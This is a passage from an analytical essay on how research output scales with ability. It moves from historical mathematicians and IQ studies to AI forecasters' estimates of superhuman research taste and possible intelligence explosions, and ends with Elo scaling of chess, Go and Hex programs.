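|---|---|
| 10 times better at one factor, equal at seven | 10 times |
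| 33 percent better at all eight | about 10 times |
| 50 percent better at all eight | about 25 times |
| 50 percent better at seven, a tenth as good at one | about 1.7 times |
| 10 times better at one, half as good at seven | about 8 percent |

A modest improvement in every factor behind research output is worth as much as an enormous improvement in one, and a single serious weakness can cancel most of the gains from the others. This is a reason to expect large returns if AI systems improve in general intelligence, which would presumably raise several factors together. It is also a reason to expect disappointing returns from a system that is superhuman at some parts of research and poor at others.

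The exact numbers are not very reliable, because Shockley had no independent way to count the factors and the result depends heavily on how many there are. A 50 percent advantage in each factor gives a fivefold gain with four factors and about a 130-fold gain with twelve. His list also describes the work of publishing a paper. Someone developing an AI model inside a company does not need the determination to submit a paper to a journal, but does need to design and run experiments. Finally, a hundredfold gain in one factor does not always multiply output by a hundred, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for faster coding illustrates.

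Some factors also have a natural maximum. Suppose each of the eight is the chance of getting one step right, and that this chance is 53 percent for the median researcher and 80 percent for the best. The best researcher then produces about 25 times as much as the median. An AI system that never failed at any step would produce about six times as much as the best researcher, and could not improve further. Choosing the problem may be an exception, since one problem can be worth a thousand times as much as another. A researcher who was perfect at every other step could still gain by finding better problems.

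## What the most extreme human minds produced

The Olympiad and precocious-youth studies report averages over hundreds or thousands of people, so we can learn little from them about the few people at the very top. Leading scientists have occasionally described a peer as far more able than the rest of them. If research output keeps rising with ability, such a person should have produced far more than the others. Checking this requires evidence of ability that doesn't come from the research itself, and that evidence is often poor for the most famous cases.

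### John von Neumann

Most of the evidence about von Neumann (1903–1957) concerns his speed. The mathematician George Pólya said that von Neumann was the only student he was ever afraid of, because he might come up after a lecture with the solution to a problem Pólya had just called unsolved. The physicist Enrico Fermi told a colleague that von Neumann could calculate in his head ten times as fast as Fermi could. Halmos (1973), a former assistant of von Neumann's, recalls in *The Legend of John von Neumann* a lecture in which von Neumann remarked that four combinations of properties were possible and stopped to check that each one occurred. The check took him about two seconds, while listeners who had studied the subject with him for some time needed about ten.

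The childhood stories are less reliable. Halmos repeats one in which von Neumann, at six, could divide eight-digit numbers in his head, but warns that many such stories are "undocumented and unverifiable". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a recent biography states it as fact. The writer Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, attributes the story to a popular author who misremembered a remark about the adult von Neumann, though a reply there traces it back to Halmos. As an adult, von Neumann could multiply such numbers with little effort, according to MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics*. But so could Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century performer who multiplied two eight-digit numbers in 54 seconds and was known for calculation rather than for proving theorems.

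Von Neumann's output was large and unusually varied. At 20 he published the definition of ordinal numbers that mathematicians still use, and in the late 1920s he wrote nearly one major paper a month. His collected works list more than 150 papers, about 60 of them in pure mathematics, 60 in applied mathematics and 20 in physics. Paul Erdős, a mathematician ten years younger, wrote far more papers, about 1,500.

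In several of von Neumann's fields, someone else made the deeper discovery. He worked on the foundations of mathematics for years, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Within about ten weeks of hearing this, von Neumann derived a second major theorem from it, then learned that Gödel had already found it. Hoel adds that the "von Neumann architecture" of computers owes much to the engineers John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert. A colleague circulated von Neumann's report on their planned machine with only von Neumann's name on it.

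Von Neumann's friends noticed the same unevenness. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought Einstein's mind was more penetrating and more original than von Neumann's. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam wrote that von Neumann admired the gift for guessing new truths but did not believe he had it in the highest degree. If they were right, von Neumann was many times faster than other great scientists at some kinds of thinking but no better than the best of them at finding deep ideas. Under Shockley's formula, a tenfold lead in one factor would produce tenfold output, but von Neumann did not produce ten times as much as Einstein or Gödel by any obvious measure. Fast calculation, like fast coding, probably speeds up only part of the work.

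Hoel attributes much of von Neumann's ability to the private tutors, several of them distinguished mathematicians, who taught him throughout his childhood. This matters for explaining where ability comes from, but much less for the ability–output curve (the relation between a researcher's measured ability and research output), except that the same upbringing also gave him contacts and opportunities.

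### Srinivasa Ramanujan

Ramanujan (1887–1920) left almost no evidence of his ability apart from his mathematical work. He failed his college examinations in India after neglecting every subject except mathematics, which he had largely taught himself from a book that listed thousands of theorems with few proofs. In 1913 he sent some of his results to G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge, who brought him to England the next year.

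Erdős recalled that Hardy once scored mathematicians for pure talent on a scale of 0 to 100. Hardy gave himself 25, his collaborator J. E. Littlewood 30, and Ramanujan 100. He gave 80 to David Hilbert, perhaps the most influential mathematician of the time. These are a great expert's opinions, but Hardy judged Ramanujan's talent by reading his theorems, so using the score to predict those theorems would be circular.

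Ramanujan published 37 papers and filled notebooks with nearly 3,900 results, mostly formulas. In the last year of his life, while seriously ill, he wrote down more than 600 formulas without proofs. Probably no contemporary could match him at finding such formulas. But Hilbert changed more of mathematics as a whole, and Hardy and Littlewood wrote nearly a hundred papers together. Some of Ramanujan's results were already known in Europe, and some of his early claims about prime numbers were false because he had never learned the branch of mathematics they required.

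Ramanujan spent about five years in Cambridge, much of it in poor health, and died at 32. Nobody knows whether, with another thirty years, he would have achieved several times as much as Hilbert or about as much.

### Terence Tao

Tao, born in Australia in 1975, is the best of the three cases because the evidence of his ability came before his research. At eight he scored 760 on the mathematics part of the SAT. Children in the 1-in-10,000 group of the precocious youth study took it at about 13 and averaged 729. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, he won a bronze medal at 10, a silver at 11 and a gold just after turning 13. He is still the youngest person to have won gold.

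Terence Tao had a doctorate from Princeton by 21 and a Fields Medal at 31, and he has written more than 300 papers. With Ben Green he proved that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of any length. With Emmanuel Candès and others he helped found compressed sensing, a way to reconstruct a signal or image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. In 2015 he solved a problem Erdős had posed in the 1930s about sequences of plus and minus ones.

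Three other people were awarded the Fields Medal in 2006, including Grigori Perelman, who declined it. Perelman had a perfect Olympiad score as a teenager, published very little, and proved the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for about a century. Tao has published far more papers across a far wider range of topics, but many mathematicians would call Perelman's proof the greater single achievement. Comparing the two therefore depends on how many good papers one considers equal to proving a century-old conjecture, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

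### When test scores and achievement disagree

Terman's study is the usual evidence that exceptional IQ scores do not lead to exceptional research. He chose 1,528 children with an average IQ of 151. Seventy-seven of them scored between 177 and 200, but none became what many people would consider an unambiguous genius, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Do super high IQ children end up successful?* (2018). Terman had also rejected Shockley and Alvarez. Shockley scored 129, according to Clynes's *How to raise a genius* (2016).

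The result proves little because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's procedure on 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate. Two laureates among 168,000 children is one in 84,000. By a rough calculation, even if each chosen child had been 20 times as likely to win as the average candidate, Terman should have expected only 0.36 winners and had about a 70 percent chance of getting none.

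Very high childhood scores also overstate adult ability, because the children who score highest on one test have usually had some luck. If scores at 11 correlate at 0.8 with adult ability, a group that averages 151 as children will average about 141 as adults. This may partly explain why a New York elementary school for children with very high IQs produced many well-paid graduates but no Nobel laureates.

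In a study published in 1952, the psychologist Anne Roe chose 64 eminent American scientists and gave them unusually hard tests. She converted the results to the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

The last row leaves out the physicists because they found the mathematical test too easy. The medians are well above the average of roughly 130 for people with science doctorates. If ability beyond that level were useless, eminent scientists should have scored about the same as ordinary ones. But the lowest scores show that a scientist could become eminent without an extreme score on every test. *Roe's scientists* (2013) lists the scientists' names, including Alvarez, whom Terman had rejected as a child.

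Roe's findings and Terman's are compatible. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a million have an extreme score, 20 of the million become eminent scientists, and 10 of those 20 are extreme scorers. Then 90 percent of the extreme scorers never become eminent, as in Terman's study, although an extreme scorer is about 10,000 times as likely to become eminent as anybody else.

Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, reportedly scored 124 on an IQ test at school, a level that about one person in 18 reaches. Slate Star Codex's *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) notes that the test may have favoured verbal over mathematical ability, and that a single result can be badly wrong. One reader's first score on an online test was almost 20 points off, an error that should officially happen to one person in 15,000 but that people often report. As a student, Feynman also won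 the Putnam, a very hard US mathematics competition, and left before the time was up. His biographer James Gleick, quoted in the forum discussion *Low IQs of Scientists*, wrote that the gap between Feynman and the next competitor astounded the scorers. The 124 is better evidence that school IQ tests are unreliable at the top of the range than that Feynman had ordinary ability.

### Why nobody did a hundred times more

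Von Neumann and Tao each covered several times as much ground as most leading mathematicians of their day, which suggests that extra ability still helps at the top of the human range. But nobody in the history of science seems to have done a hundred times as much as their best contemporaries. That could mean that returns to ability run out, or that the best person is never much more able than the next best.

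If ability follows a normal distribution, the ablest of two billion people, roughly the world's population in 1930, will on average be only about half an SD above the tenth ablest. Suppose the ablest produces twice as much as the tenth. If each SD multiplies output by the same factor, that factor is four. This is a steep return compared with the one among Olympiad contestants, where a score one SD higher went with only a third more papers. For the ablest to produce a hundred times as much as the tenth, each SD would have to multiply output by 10,000. Few people who expect high returns expect anything like that, so the lack of such a scientist is not evidence against their view.

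Most of those two billion people never had the chance to become scientists, so the real pool was smaller and the gaps between its top members were wider. In a pool of 10,000, the best is about three-quarters of an SD above the tenth best, so a hundredfold lead would still require each SD to multiply output more than 400 times. The calculation fails if ability has a heavy tail, with a few people far beyond all the others. Pólya's and Fermi's remarks hint at such a tail, but they describe how fast von Neumann thought, and a ratio of thinking times can't be converted into SDs of ability.

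Human limits also restrict a researcher's total output. Nobody can write 10,000 serious papers, however good their ideas are. Von Neumann died at 53 and spent much of his later life on government committees.

### People known only by their work

The history of science also leaves out people of extreme ability whom nobody recognized, which makes extreme ability look more productive than it is. Two other Cambridge mathematicians had returned Ramanujan's letters without comment before he wrote to Hardy. If Hardy had done the same, Ramanujan might have remained a clerk in Madras, with great ability and little output, and nobody would now include him in the comparison.

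Fame distorts the measurement of ability too. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* discusses an attempt by Terman's colleague Catharine Cox to estimate the childhood IQs of 301 historical figures from their biographies. Biographers look for early signs of genius in people already known to be geniuses, so they tend to find them. The scientists with the greatest output have usually also been lucky in their problems, colleagues and timing, so anyone who infers their ability from their work will mistake some of that luck for ability.

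Choosing people by their early record avoids most of this, as long as the sample isn't then narrowed to those who became famous. Raúl Chávez Sarmiento of Peru won an Olympiad bronze at 11, making him the second-youngest medallist up to then. He won gold two years later and finished a Harvard doctorate in 2024, at 26. That is an excellent start, but 26 is a fairly normal age for a doctorate, and Tao had his by 21. A fair test would follow everyone with such a record for a whole career, but there are so few that one person like Tao would dominate the average.

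Even perfect records of these people would be weak evidence about a mind outside the human range, such as the AI system in the opening case. Any limit these people share might come from human memory and lifespan, which need not constrain an AI system. The examples of von Neumann, Ramanujan and Tao also come from mathematics, where researchers can test most of their ideas with pen and paper, unlike in machine learning.

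## Extrapolating from the best human researchers to better ones

Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate how much a researcher better than any human would achieve. They can't observe one, so they estimate how much more the best human researcher achieves than the median one, and assume that another equal step up in ability would multiply output by the same factor. If the best researcher achieves three times as much as the median one, an AI system one step above the best would achieve nine times as much as the median, and a system two steps above would achieve 27 times as much.

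### Eight answers and a tenfold gain

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person, compared with everyone being as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the replies. For research taste, excluding engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25.

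The "superhuman AI researcher" in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast matches the best human, so they needed to know what a company would gain by raising all its present staff to that level. A real company already employs some of the best people, and they guessed that it stands halfway, on a multiplicative scale, between all-median and all-best staff. The remaining gain is therefore 2.5, the square root of the estimated 6.25-fold gain from all-median to all-best. They multiplied this by 7 for speed and 3 for the number of researchers, which gives 52.5, then cut the result by about half, to 26, because near-identical copies would share blind spots. A separate calculation from another survey gave 24, and because the two results were so close, they settled on a progress multiplier of 25.

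The "superintelligent AI researcher" is two further best-to-median gaps above the best human. For this step they used 3.25 instead of 6.25, because they expected coding to be so fast by then that taste would be the main constraint:

- 3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10.6, rounded to 10
- 25 × 10 = 250

The tenfold gain comes from a single survey result, and squaring that result magnifies any error in it. The multiplier would be 100 if the true ratio were 2, and 625 if it were 5.

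The tenfold gain is partly a matter of definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance between researchers by the value of their labour, on a logarithmic scale, so a system two gaps above the best human is defined as worth about ten times as much. Their forecast accounts for diminishing returns in the difficulty of building such a system. They suppose that a company has done ten years' worth of research when its AI systems match its median researcher, and needs five more years' worth to match its best. This increases the total by half, from 10 to 15. If each further gap also requires the total to grow by half, two more gaps require a total of 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34 years' worth, or about 19 more. Human staff would take about 19 years to do that research. With AI researchers working at 25 times the human rate and rising, the median forecast is about four months.

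Plain extrapolation would have given a progress multiplier of about 18 for the next milestone, a system far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 8 as a rough allowance for diminishing returns.

### A curve measured in standard deviations

The later model from AI Futures Project turns the same idea into a continuous curve. It assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, so each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. In the December 2025 version, the best researcher in a thousand, at 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, or about 1.5 times per SD. A system six SDs above the median would have about 14 times the median taste, and one at nine SDs about 50 times.

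In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that having five times the taste means getting five times as much value from the same experiment compute. At nine SDs, one experiment would therefore be worth about fifty of the median researcher's. The model also includes a limit on taste, so the curve eventually bends below the exponential, but the limit makes little difference around the human range. The model therefore assumes that returns diminish only well above the human maximum.

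A gain of 1.5 times per SD is not outlandish. Among Olympiad contestants, a score one SD higher was associated with about a third more mathematics papers and 60 percent more citations. The similarity may be a coincidence, since an SD of contest score among teenagers is not the same as an SD of taste among AI researchers.

The model's developers also surveyed twelve people to find out whether the gain per SD shrinks near the top. They divided the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the best researcher by the gain per SD between the median researcher and the best. A ratio of 1 means an SD is worth the same in both ranges, and one well below 1 would mean the gain shrinks near the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of a thousand, and 0.95 if the best of a hundred.

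These answers show almost no flattening, but a survey like this could easily miss it. The best researcher in a thousand is about 2.15 times as good as one at the 90th percentile on the model's curve, and would be about 1.75 times as good if gains were additive. Few people could say which figure describes their most talented colleague. Yet after two more gaps, an AI system would have about 14 times the best human's taste if gains are multiplicative, and only 2.5 times if they are additive.

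In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate of the best-to-median ratio from 3.7 to 4. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, attributes the increase to a then-unpublished evaluation of AI systems' taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 4, and Halstead chose 4.35.

| Estimate | Taste of the best human, relative to the median | Taste two gaps above the best human, relative to the best |
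|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | 3.25 | 11 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 16 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 19 |

Another setting controls how fast AI systems' taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland also raised this setting, from 2.1 to 2.3. Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3. The developers base it on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range at other tasks.

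These changes could tip the model into a software intelligence explosion. Lifland told AXRP that the condition for one driven by taste alone is m > β. Here β is how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of accumulated research it takes to make software ten times more efficient, and m is how many orders of magnitude of taste the AI systems gain from that efficiency gain. The value of m rises with the number of SDs they gain and with how much taste each SD adds.

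With the December settings, m was less than β. A rough calculation that holds the rest of the model fixed suggests that, with Lifland's two changes, each doubling takes about 6 percent longer than the last, instead of 20 percent longer. With Kokotajlo's two values, each doubling would take about 11 percent less time than the last, which is an explosion. The August update also made very fast explosions less likely by including the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better methods.

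### Rank and standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt asks how much better AI researchers get for a given amount of progress. His median guess is that a company's effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after it fully automates its research. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he supposes that each tenfold increase lets the company run three times as many copies of its AI researchers, at 1.25 times the speed, and also makes each copy better. He measures this improvement in quality on two scales.

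Greenblatt uses two scales, rank and standard deviations (SDs). Each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI system's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20, for example from 1,000th best to 50th best. To extend the ranking beyond first place, he imagines choosing the best person from many Earths. On the SD scale, each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 SDs. He based that figure partly on exams, where GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one SD higher.

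The next table shows how the two scales relate in a field of two million people, if ability follows a normal distribution.

| SDs above the median | Approximate position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | 320,000th |
| 2 | 45,500th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | best of 2 Earths |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths |

Going from one SD above the median to two improves a person's rank about sevenfold, while going from six to seven improves it almost 800-fold, because people become rarer at an increasing rate towards the end of a normal distribution. Greenblatt's two scales agree around two SDs, where a gain of 1.2 SDs is also a roughly twentyfold gain in rank. Higher up, a twentyfold gain in rank corresponds to fewer and fewer SDs. If x is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute and *a* is a constant, the share of people still better than the AI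 system is about 10^(−ax) on the rank scale and about 10^(−(ax)²) on the SD scale, where it shrinks much faster.

Greenblatt guesses that AI systems will be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher when full automation arrives. After six orders of magnitude, the rank scale makes them as good as the best researcher from about six million Earths. That is about 2.4 SDs above the best human, compared with about 6.7 on the SD scale. If each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5, as in the AI Futures Model, their taste would be nearly 3 times the best human's on the rank scale and about 17 times on the SD scale. The calculation is crude because Greenblatt and the AI Futures Model measure SDs in different populations, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

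In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt favours measuring researcher quality by rank near the top of the human range and by standard deviations (SDs) beyond it. He thinks the SD scale predicts faster progress among top humans than AI systems have made. Far above top humans, he thinks the rank scale predicts progress that is too slow. He cites Go, where he expects the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Research may not resemble Go in this way.

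Greenblatt also estimates that human variation runs out somewhere around 7 to 9 SDs, because a human brain can only be so large and so efficient. On that estimate, no person could be at 11 SDs, so placing an AI system there only describes a point on a curve extended past the human range. He warns that returns might diminish sharply just beyond that range, even if they show no sign of doing so within it.

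### The argument for large headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best result so far and the best possible. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the headroom in taste above the best humans is at least a factor of 1,000. The fullest argument for such a view is a forum comment titled *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, whose name combines "taste" and "singularity". It runs as follows:

1. Researchers differ greatly in taste. The very best may have ten times as much as someone at the 90th percentile, and the top of the distribution shows no sign of meeting a limit.
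2. The causes of these differences are small. The best researchers have nearly the same brains, genes and experience as other good ones.
3. If the human population were trillions of times larger, it would therefore include people with brains much like those of today's best researchers and at least ten times their taste.
4. Human brains are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Designs that differ from them by up to a factor of 1,000 in size, experience and so on should include some with much better taste still.

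According to the comment, it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had come close to the best design after exploring so few.

The evidence for large differences in taste is thin. The comment's tenfold gap between the 90th percentile and the best is about five times the gap on the AI Futures Model's curve, and both figures are people's impressions. The eight people in the 2025 survey were acquaintances of the forecasters, so they may have shared the forecasters' outlook, and they had to imagine two companies that have never existed. Answers to such questions can be inconsistent. In the other survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of how much faster AI would progress averaged about fivefold, but their separate estimates for each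 cause of the speed-up, multiplied together, averaged 14-fold. That nearly threefold discrepancy is almost as large as the whole gap of 3.25 in taste.

Colleagues also tend to recognise the best researcher by results, which depend on luck, teammates and computers as well as taste. This would make the gap in taste look larger than it is. But companies hire selectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, so the whole human range would be much wider than the range inside one company.

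Step 2 is more persuasive. Human brains are so alike that severalfold differences in taste probably don't require an enormous physical change. But even if one small change had a large effect, the next might not. Suppose again that one in five of the best researcher's ideas works. Raising that success rate could yield at most five times as many improvements, so a 1,000-fold gain would also require the improvements to be worth 200 times as much on average. That may be possible, since some improvements are far more valuable than others, but comparing human researchers can't establish it.

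The absence of flattening at the top is also weak evidence, because the data end at the best living researcher and the limit may lie just beyond. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate beyond that point using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, they suggest that the best possible human may be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their ordinary peers. They call this reasoning "hand-wavy" and "highly speculative". It also supports only a small part of the headroom they propose, since one more such gap is worth perhaps a factor of ten and the remaining factor of 100 or more has to come from minds unlike human ones.

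### A thousand Earths

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a thousand Earths, or a million. They argue that all those people would include a researcher with perhaps ten times the taste of anyone alive today, who could make the same progress with a tenth of the experiments.

More Earths would almost certainly contain someone better than the best person on this one. Whether that person would be ten times better depends on the shape of the distribution. The table below uses the curve from the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model and assumes 1,000 researchers on each Earth.

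| Number of Earths | Best researcher, SDs above the median | Taste relative to the best on one Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 trillion | 7.9 | 7.7 |

On this curve, the best researcher from a thousand Earths would have only twice the taste of the best from one. A tenfold gain would take more than a hundred trillion Earths, well past the point where Greenblatt expects human variation to run out. The comment's figure of "trillions" fits the curve much better than a thousand does.

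A thousand Earths could be enough if the distribution of taste had a heavier tail. Suppose that researchers with twice as much taste are always eight times as rare, however high one starts. Then those with ten times as much are 1,000 times as rare, and a thousand Earths would be just enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the distribution of taste as heavy-tailed, but elsewhere in the same forecast they assume a lognormal distribution, whose far tail is thinner than this. Nobody has enough data on research taste to distinguish between the two distributions.

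The stronger reason to expect headroom, which doesn't depend on this calculation, is that AI systems can differ from human minds. An AI system can be larger than a brain, and its designers can change how it learns and what kind of training it gets. In a reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Greenblatt suggested having AI systems predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments and then learn from the real outcomes. No human researcher gets that much practice with such clear feedback. Such training is a plausible way to exceed the best human's taste, even if no particular curve continues, but it is unclear by how much. Greenblatt had no strong view on how much the returns from algorithmic progress would increase with better taste.

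### Pay as evidence of ability

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top AI researchers. Companies that pay one researcher many times as much as another presumably believe the first is far more valuable. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at leading companies and perhaps hundreds of times as much as a postdoctoral researcher.

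But a small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs only when one person's work reaches a large market and a greater number of less able people would be a poor substitute for the best. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, yet far more people remember him than the runner who came second.

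AI research meets both conditions. The same few models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so one improvement reaches all of them. As an invented example, suppose a very good researcher's work adds 1 percent to a company's annual revenue of $20 billion, and the best researcher's adds 1.5 percent. The best researcher is only one and a half times as productive, but is worth an extra $100 million a year.

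A company also can't easily replace its best researcher with two slightly weaker ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments. The best researcher would gain insights from three, and a very good researcher from two. More very good researchers would mostly find the same two insights, so the company will pay heavily for the third. Competition between companies raises pay further, because each believes a small lead could be worth trillions of dollars. Top researchers may also know the results of a rival's expensive experiments, and many manage teams, so their pay reflects more than their own taste.

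Because of the superstar effect, a researcher could command enormous pay whether they were 1.5 times better than others or 100 times better. Forecasters therefore can't use pay to tell whether gaps in ability are small or large, and those who give it up as evidence are left mostly with their surveys. The effect is still some evidence that quality matters, because companies would have little reason to pay so much for one outstanding researcher if many very good ones could do the same work.

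Experiments could replace pay and opinion as evidence of how much taste varies. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares how much experiment compute AI systems and 24 recruited human experts need on research problems.

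## What game-playing programs show about returns to capability

Board games are the one field where people have measured performance far above the human maximum for decades. The highest chess rating a human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in May 2014. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) rates the chess program Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021. In Go, it rates the program AlphaGo Zero at 5135 and the human champion, Shin Jinseo, at 3800.

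A lead in Elo rating converts into odds. If one player is D points ahead of another,

odds = 10^(D/400)

The odds are the ratio of the two players' expected scores against each other, with a draw counting as half a point for each. Stockfish's lead of 665 rating points over Carlsen's peak means odds of about 46 to 1, and AlphaGo Zero's lead over Shin means about 2,200 to 1. Both figures are rough because the strongest programs play mostly against each other, and ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, as the Stockfish developers warn.

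### Searching further ahead

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and evaluates the positions they lead to. One move by one player is a ply. In 1982 the computer scientist Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper) tested how much looking one ply further helps. He ran 20-game matches between copies of Belle, then the world champion among chess computers, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other, at depths from 3 to 8. The deeper version was stronger by 246 points on average. In 1983 he and J. H. Condon ran a second experiment of 300 games at depths from 4 to 9 and found a gain of 217 points per ply. Each extra ply meant examining about 5.5 times as many positions, so Belle gained roughly 90 to 100 points from every doubling of computing power.

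Ken Thompson's first experiment showed no sign of diminishing returns, and his second showed only a hint. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that 20-game matches were far too short to settle the question and estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. He then ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 added 169 rating points, but searching 12 instead of 11 added only 84.

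As the depths increased, the deeper version of Fritz kept losing about 11 percent of its games, but its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent and its draws rose from 31 to 52 percent. It won about four games for every loss in the first match and three in the last, a much smaller decline than the one in rating points. The returns diminished largely because two strong players often draw.

Later measurements show the same pattern. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that people once thought doubling a program's speed added 50 points, but that by 2014 the estimate was closer to 30. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network from scratch in two and a half days, on hardware that cost $43 to rent, and then tested it with different amounts of search.

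| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The ratings come from matches of 100 games against Stockfish 13, so each is uncertain by about 50 points. The two largest searches explored several lines of play at once, which saves time but can make the search less effective. Even so, the fall from 469 points to 137 is too large to be due to chance. The last tenfold increase in search still improved play at a level well above any human's.

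### Training stronger players

In all of these experiments the program stayed the same but searched more, like a researcher who spends longer on each decision. Extra computing power during training produces a better player, which is closer to an improvement in researcher quality.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game only by playing against itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved copies of the networks at intervals during training and had every pair of copies play 1,024 games.

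On every board, the best rating stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Ratings rose smoothly, without the jumps that Jones had thought possible, which might have meant that a program had found a key insight.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, using about 2,000 trained programs. In both games, ratings rose by about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, which might come from the games themselves or from how the networks grew.

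Thompson, Ge and Manso studied 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which computing power grew a hundred-million-fold, and 104 Go programs from 1990 onwards. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go.

Chess hardware and software improved over the same years, so a historical comparison like this can overstate the gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat him in 1997. Still, one straight line fits chess programs from novice level to hundreds of points above Carlsen, with a typical error of 180 points, so the returns did not run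 out at or near the human maximum.

### Logarithmic in points, a power law in odds

Thompson and colleagues conclude that programs need exponentially more computing power for linear improvements. Like Thorstad's similar claim, this holds for rating points but not for odds. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it adds about 500 points, which gives odds of 10^(500/400), or about 18 to 1, against the original program.

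Neumann and Gros give the general rule. If each player has a strength, defined so that the ratio of two strengths is the odds between them, and a tenfold increase in compute adds c rating points, then

strength ∝ compute^(c/400)

A game-playing program's rating grows with the logarithm of its compute, so its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as a power of compute. If the exponent is 1, doubling compute doubles those odds.

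| Measurement | Points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Doubling compute multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training | about 500 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training | 220 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Braun's network, 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

On the odds scale, returns increase in Hex and diminish in the other games, though they diminish much more mildly than the word "logarithmic" suggests.

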